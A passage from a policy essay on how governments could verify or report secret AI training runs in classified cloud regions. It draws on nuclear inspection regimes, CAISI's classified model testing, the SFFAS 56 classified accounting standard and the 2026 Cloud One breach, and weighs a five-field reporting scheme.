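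Nuclear safeguards are narrower. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries without nuclear weapons do not divert nuclear material to make them. An agreement called the Additional Protocol gives IAEA inspectors wider access, often at 24 hours' notice. The host country can protect commercial secrets and information that could help others build a bomb, but it must not stop inspectors from checking for undeclared nuclear material. The protocol is voluntary, and *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out that the most worrying states can decline it.

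The American version of the protocol goes further and excludes activities of direct national security significance. The five nuclear powers recognised by the nuclear treaty may keep their weapons, so the IAEA has no need to see their military sites. A treaty on training runs could copy that exclusion only if its members accepted that some of them might train models of any size in secret.

The IAEA's inspection of Iran's Parchin military complex is an example of managed access at a military site. In 2012 the agency asked to visit a building there, where it suspected past work on nuclear explosives. Iran agreed only in 2015, and Iranian staff took the samples while the agency watched through cameras. The samples contained two particles of man-made uranium, too little to establish what had happened there. The agency said building work at the site since its first request had seriously weakened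 its ability to investigate.

Agreements between two countries have allowed closer inspections. Under New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons, each side sent officers to the other's missile bases. The host covered the warheads, and the visitors counted the covered objects without seeing their design. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026. According to Uppsala University (2026), governments reached 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the following decade.

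Inspectors under two-country agreements usually work for the other country. Uppsala University's *Who Watches?* found this in 58 of 61 verification mechanisms. An agreement between the United States and China on training runs might therefore send Chinese officials into American Top Secret cloud regions, which would be harder for Washington to accept than staff of an international body.

Researchers have also tested whether inspectors can confirm that something is absent without learning what is there. The *Menzingen Verification Experiment Report* (2023), from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), describes a trial inspection based on a treaty that would remove nuclear weapons from storage sites at certain military bases. The inspectors used radiation measurements to confirm that stored items were not nuclear, without needing to know what the items were.

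### Where the comparison with computing fails

Inspectors can use a radiation detector to distinguish a nuclear warhead from a conventional one because the materials differ. But the chips used to train a model may be identical to those used to run one, so inspectors would have to examine what the machines were doing. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the host of an inspection may cover computers or switch them off.

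Nuclear material also leaves traces. In 1992, IAEA samples taken after the work was over showed that North Korea had separated plutonium more often than it had declared. North Korea then refused access to two sites, calling them military. Training leaves no such residue in the chips. Inspectors who arrived after a run would have to rely on logs, stored models or records from monitoring equipment already in place, all of which could contain secrets in a classified region. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) considers physical inspections of data centres possible now, but labour-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring.

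It is also harder to say what inspectors should measure for AI. A given quantity of enriched uranium has much the same military value from year to year, but a limit in FLOP becomes less strict as training methods improve, unless governments keep lowering it. Another article from Uppsala University (2026) puts the cycle of change in AI at 6 to 24 months, whereas the chemical inspection rules of 1997 still largely work.

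*Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) argues that, despite these differences, checking an AI treaty need be no harder than the problems nuclear inspectors have already solved, given enough preparation. It recommends developing hardware checks that protect privacy, and building an incomplete inspection system early so that governments can quickly close its gaps when they have the will. The argument is most convincing for counting hardware. Inspectors could walk through a classified region under escort, with screens and labels covered, and compare the number of racks with the register, much as they counted covered warheads. They could also confirm that machines were switched off.

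New START limited how many weapons each side could deploy, so its inspectors mostly needed a count. A treaty on training runs would limit how governments used chips they were allowed to own. Where no method can provide enough assurance, Scher and colleagues' draft would require the chips to be switched off and inspectors to confirm that they stay off. An intelligence agency whose analysts used the region every day would be very unlikely to accept that.

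Daley (2026) recounts in *Proving the Negative* that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to check a complete ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. They never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that summer banned tests in the air, in space and under water but not underground, where they were much harder to detect from abroad. A comparable AI treaty would limit the number of chips or the size of data centres, but not what governments did with the machines inside.

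## Whether a cleared reporting channel could close the gap

An agency could use a cleared channel to tell a few outside officials what it is training, and some of the groundwork exists already. Providers meter their chips, agencies keep test results, and the Commerce Department has agreements that let it test companies' models in classified settings. But no public rule requires an agency to report a training run because of its size. Such a duty could close much of the gap inside the US government if the recipient could act on reports and did not depend entirely on the president. It would not satisfy a foreign government that wanted proof, and the public would learn very little from it.

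### Who would report, and to whom

Only the agency's programme office always has all the information, so it would have to write most of the report. An agency that wanted to avoid questions could file late, understate the run's size or decide that the run did not qualify. The provider has less reason to do any of this and holds the metering records, but it does not know which model the agency started from or how the agency tested the result. A contractor's engineers would know both if they did the training, but an agency might not use a contractor.

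The agency could therefore file the report while the provider separately confirmed the chip-hours. Heim and colleagues proposed a similar check for commercial developers. In the imagined run on 25,000 Blackwell Ultra chips, if the agency reported 10^26 FLOP and the provider confirmed 31 million chip-hours, the chips would have averaged 40 per cent of their peak speed, which is normal. If the agency reported 2 × 10^25, the average would be 8 per cent, low enough to justify asking why. There might be an innocent explanation, since analysts could have been using the same chips to run finished models.

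An agency could defeat this check by splitting a training run among several of the five companies that hold the CIA's cloud contract, unless the recipient added up each customer's confirmations. The check also fails for government-owned machines, such as El Capitan, because no provider keeps a separate record.

Choosing who should receive the reports is harder. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing office, has the most relevant experience. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations of AI models, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. But its agreements are with companies, and it has no power to demand anything from an intelligence agency.

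The Office of the Director of National Intelligence has more authority over the intelligence agencies, but much less over an Army weapons project or a nuclear weapons laboratory. The National Security Agency (NSA) has a wider reach. Edwards (2026) reported in *Trump Releases National Security Systems Cybersecurity Policy* that President Trump made the NSA's director the national manager for national security systems in June 2026. But the NSA is also one of the agencies most likely to train a large model, so it could be receiving its own reports.

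A congressional committee is the only one of these candidates outside the executive branch. The intelligence committees can already demand information about intelligence work, but the armed services committees oversee ordinary military programmes. In one workable arrangement, cleared CAISI staff would analyse each report and the responsible committee would get a copy at the same time.

### What would trigger a report, and what would follow

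A reporting threshold of 10^26 FLOP works badly when an agency starts from a finished model. Suppose a company trained the original with 5 × 10^26 FLOP. If the count includes that work, even a small fine-tuning job on secret documents triggers a report, and the recipient has to sort through dozens of trivial reports. If the count covers only the agency's own computing, the agency could add 9 × 10^25 FLOP of reinforcement learning and report nothing. A threshold of 10^25 FLOP for new computing would require a report for that project but not for routine fine-tuning. The hypothetical cluster would reach that threshold in about five days.

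Michelle De Mooy, an AI policy consultant, argues in Tech Policy Press that any such figure should be only a first screen, because cheap adjustments after training can change a model's abilities. She would add tests for dangerous abilities. Executive Order 14409 already created classified benchmarks for hacking ability. The order applies them to developers' models and does not mention models that agencies train, but an agency could run the same tests on its own models. These tests would still miss a model that was dangerous for another reason, such as skill in designing pathogens.

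De Mooy also wants every review of a commercial model to end with written reasons and one of five outcomes: approval, approval with conditions, limited deployment, a delay of set length, or a restriction under a named legal power. If the deadline passed without a decision, the company could release the model. The same default would protect an agency from waiting indefinitely for a slow reviewer, but an overworked or timid reviewer could approve everything by letting deadlines pass.

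A government overseer could have the power to pause a run without contradicting President Trump's June memorandum on AI in national security, because its ban on disabling military AI systems applies only to a "commercial entity or adversary". The White House also requires these systems to be controllable, and defines controllability as the ability to monitor their operation and take corrective action.

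The channel would also need a penalty for failing to report. De Mooy suggests that a reviewing authority's failure to report should lead to notifying an inspector general or Congress and publishing a log of waivers, and that the scheme should expire if the lapses continue. Notifying an inspector general or Congress would suit a classified region, but a public log might not, since an entry could reveal the project that the waiver was meant to hide.

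### A report with five fields

Suppose that the agency in the imagined run had to file only five facts.

| Field | Possible entry | What an overseer gains | What a leak would reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsoring agency | The agency and its programme office | Someone to question, and a way to add up one customer's runs | Who has a large AI project, and whose staff a spy should approach |
| Compute used | 10^26 FLOP | A figure to compare with the provider's chip-hours | The scale of the effort |
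| Dates | 1 March to 20 April 2028 | Whether there is still time to ask questions before anyone uses the model | When the model could be ready |
| Base model | A named open model | Which projects are affected if someone finds a flaw in that model | A public model to search for weaknesses that the secret one may share |
| Safety tests done | Hacking ability and resistance to shutdown, but not biology | Which dangers nobody has checked | What the model is probably for, and where it may be weak |

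Some of the fields reveal more together than apart. Anyone who had the compute and the dates, and guessed the chip type, could work out the size of the cluster:

10^26 ÷ (51 × 86,400 × 2.25 × 10^15 × 0.4) ≈ 25,000 chips.

No provider publishes that number for a classified region. The dates could also help a foreign intelligence service that watches data centres from outside. It might have a list of sites that drew about 50 megawatts that spring without knowing which was training a model, and the report would narrow the list considerably.

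Vaguer entries would reduce the damage. If the agency reported the compute only as a range (10^26 to 10^27 FLOP) and the dates only by quarter, a thief could work out that the region had at least about 14,000 such chips, but not how many more. The overseer could not then compare the report with the chip-hours, so a cleared official would have to make the comparison inside the region and send out only the result.

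The list of tests may be the most revealing field in the report, even though agencies do not have to state what the model is for. An agency that tests a model thoroughly for hacking ability is probably building a hacking tool. It could avoid revealing this by running the same tests on every large model. In the June memorandum, President Trump told the NSA and the director of national intelligence to submit standard methods for testing national security AI by 3 October 2026, and agencies could use these methods for the shared tests.

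A list of completed tests does not show how the model performed. An overseer who saw "hacking ability: tested" would still need the right to see the results, which are far more sensitive than anything in the table.

The timing of the report involves a similar trade-off. Filing before the run lets the overseer ask for changes, but it also gives a spy who steals the report months of warning. Filing afterwards is safer and could still delay the model's use, but it is too late to stop the training. The agency could send its name and the planned compute before training starts, and the other details when training finishes.

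### What classified testing has shown

US agencies already run something similar for commercial models. In May 2026 CAISI announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that support testing in classified environments. According to NIST, developers often hand over models with their safeguards reduced or removed so that testers can measure what the models could do if misused. Experts from several agencies take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, which CAISI convenes on AI and national security.

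This is good evidence that companies will give a civilian office access to some of their most sensitive products, and that the office can bring in people from elsewhere in the government. It is weaker evidence that agencies would do the same. Companies have commercial reasons to cooperate with the government, which is also a large customer, while an intelligence agency gains little by disclosing its work to Commerce. CAISI has not published how many of its evaluations took place in a classified setting.

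CAISI's position changed within weeks, when the administration reportedly told it to stop publishing its findings. On 30 June, Senator Ted Budd (2026) wrote about the reported instruction to the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, and the president's science adviser. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, a summary of Wall Street Journal reporting, Cairncross was among the officials who gave the instruction, and some people in the administration thought the June executive order had assigned CAISI's work to a new group. If agencies had been sending their reports to CAISI, they might have been unsure that summer whether it was still the right office.

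The unpublished framework for testing companies' models under that order is an example of excessive secrecy. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reported that only the benchmarks and thresholds were classified, but the White House withheld the rest too, after OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. Several senators have written to the administration to ask for information about the framework, according to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026).

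De Mooy attributes two problems to the missing rules. When OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a limited group at the government's request, nobody outside could tell when the 30-day review period had started or what would justify extending it. About 100 organisations also had early access to frontier models, with no published criteria for choosing them. A channel for reporting agencies' training runs would have the same problems if its rules were secret too. Congress could pass a public law that states what triggers a report, who receives it and what deadlines apply, and keep only the reports classified.

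### What federal accounting has shown

The closest precedent for classified reporting between agencies comes from accounting. In August 2016, while preparing for its first full audit, the Defense Department warned that ordinary accounting rules would expose secrets. The Federal Accounting Standards Advisory Board (FASAB), which writes those rules, responded in 2018 with *Statement of Federal Financial Accounting Standards 56* (SFFAS 56).

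SFFAS 56 allows an agency to keep two versions of its accounts. In the public version it may move an amount from one line to another without explanation, leave out disclosures that would reveal a secret, or shift a whole organisation into another agency's accounts. The classified version must still follow the ordinary standards. The agency tells its cleared auditors whether and how it altered the public figures.

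Agencies are not allowed to tell the public whether they have used the standard. Some commenters on the draft wanted altered accounts to carry a notice, but FASAB concluded, after consulting security officials, that a notice would itself reveal a secret. It would show readers which agencies had altered their accounts, and in which years. So every agency prints the same sentence saying that accounting standards allow changes to protect classified information.

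A register of training runs could borrow that idea by requiring every agency with access to a classified region to file each quarter, even if it had nothing to report. An outsider who learned of a filing could not then infer that the agency had trained a large model, as they could if only agencies with large runs filed.

The Federation of American Scientists (FAS), which has long campaigned against excessive government secrecy, objected in *Accounting Board Okays Deceptive Budget Practices* (2018) that agencies could now misrepresent how much they spent on particular items. FASAB's defence was that agencies might otherwise have to classify their entire financial statements. Both points are fair, since readers still get a set of accounts but can no longer trust any particular line in it.

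That puts a heavy burden on the cleared auditors. FASAB had proposed requiring agencies to keep documents that would let an auditor reconcile the altered figures with the true ones, but it dropped the requirement as too detailed for an accounting standard and said it expected agencies to keep such records anyway. The Defense Department then failed each of its first seven full audits, from 2018 to 2024, largely because it could not produce reliable records. Many of the causes predate SFFAS 56, but the failures show that a clearance helps an auditor little when the records are poor. A duty to report training runs would therefore need to come with a duty to keep the metering logs and test results.

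FASAB has since issued a further interpretation of the standard that only cleared people with a need to know may read, as its *Classified Activities* explains. But the board announces that such guidance exists and gives it an unclassified title. It also consults cleared outsiders. Government Executive's *Accounting Board Sides with Secrecy Hawks on Classified Defense Spending* (2018) reported that the board held two closed reading sessions for agency staff before it approved SFFAS 56.

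### Whether a register would be a target

A file listing every large secret training run would interest any foreign intelligence service. *Hackers breach US Air Force flagship Cloud One computing platform* (Stone and Satter, 2026) reported on 27 November that technicians had found an intrusion into Cloud One, the Air Force's main cloud platform, during an upgrade within roughly the previous month. Cloud One runs on services from the same four companies that operate the classified regions, and its applications track munitions and combine radar data from across North America. The breach is limited evidence of how easily a thief could get such a file, because Stone and Satter could not establish who the hackers were, how far they got or whether they took anything.

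A person familiar with the incident told the Associated Press that the breach affected no classified or mission-critical systems (ABC News, *Hackers got into the Air Force cloud computing system*, 2026). If that is right, the hackers reached nothing above Impact Level 5, the highest unclassified level. But the claim rests on one anonymous source, and the Air Force has declined to comment. In *Cyber experts call for accountability following Cloud One breach*, Minadeo (2026) quotes Taylar Rajic of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, who asks how well classified systems can be protected if hackers reached this one so easily. The question is reasonable, but a breach of a connected, unclassified platform is weak evidence about the security of an air-gapped one.

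The breach began early in 2026, and nobody noticed it until the autumn. If intruders had access to a register for that long, they could read every new report as it arrived. The hackers also reportedly reached Cloud One's control plane, the software that administrators use to create and manage machines. Anyone who controlled that layer of a classified region could see which chips were busy and for whom, without needing a register. A cleared channel would therefore store some sensitive facts in a second place, but many of those facts would already be at risk.

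The Cloud One case supports keeping the register on a Top Secret network and off ordinary email, but isolation would not stop an insider. Edward Snowden, a contractor, copied Top Secret files from the NSA and gave them to journalists in 2013, and Jack Teixeira, a National Guard airman, posted classified documents in an online chat group in 2022 and 2023. The best protection against insiders is to store little and let few people read it, so five vague fields would be safer than a detailed file.

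### Independence and expertise

If CAISI, the NSA or the director of national intelligence received the reports, the executive branch would be reporting to itself. The June memorandum sets up this kind of internal reporting. It requires agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, but allows exceptions of up to a year. The head of the agency must personally report each exception in writing to the president's science and national security advisers within 30 days. The agency head's personal responsibility and the deadline are worth copying, but both advisers work for the president, and the memorandum does not require the agency to tell Congress.

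Internal reporting still has some value because agencies compete for money and influence, and an Energy Department official may be willing to question an NSA project. That rivalry stops helping once the president wants the project to go ahead. A statute could require that Congress receive a copy of each report at the same time, so that the White House could not quietly withhold it.

The Federal Accounting Standards Advisory Board (FASAB) offers another model. A majority of the board must approve any classified interpretation of its standard, and the members representing the Treasury, the White House budget office and the comptroller general can each block it within 45 days. The comptroller general heads the Government Accountability Office (GAO), so one of these vetoes belongs to an official outside the executive branch. A similar board could set the thresholds for training reports, though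 intelligence agencies would probably resist giving the GAO a role in their work.

Critics could also doubt that cleared overseers would understand the reports. Overseers could check the arithmetic in a five-field report in an afternoon, but they would need specialists to judge whether a test of a model's hacking ability was sound, and most of those specialists work for AI companies. Congress closed its own technical advisory body, the Office of Technology Assessment, in 1995. A committee that received a report might have nobody on staff who could question the agency's engineers.

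The government could borrow the expertise from CAISI's testers, who could brief the committees, and from the nuclear weapons laboratories, which employ cleared scientists who run large computers. In June, President Trump ordered officials to start setting up an "AI National Security Strategic Reserve" of experts from outside the government. Some would presumably come from the companies that sell models to the agencies, and they should not review their own employers' work. New experts may also wait many months for a Top Secret clearance, longer than the imagined run would last.

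### What the public would learn

A cleared channel would do little to answer the complaint in Tech Policy Press that a secretive agency's decisions are hard to contest. A citizen who objected to the NSA training a model to break into networks could not find out whether it had done so, and would have to rely on a member of Congress who could not discuss it in public.

De Mooy suggests annual unclassified statistics on how many models the government reviewed, how long the reviews took and how they ended. That would work for commercial models, where there may be dozens of reviews. Secret training runs on this scale would be so rare that a total could reveal one, for example by rising from zero to one. Spending is easier to hide, because SFFAS 56 allows a programme's cost to be moved within a budget of hundreds of billions of dollars.

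Publishing ranges instead of exact counts is a partial answer. Since 2015, US law has let companies disclose how many national security demands they receive, using bands such as 0 to 499. The government could report large training runs in the same way, perhaps starting with a band of 0 to 4. Outsiders could not then tell whether an agency had trained its first large model, because the published band would not change until the fifth.
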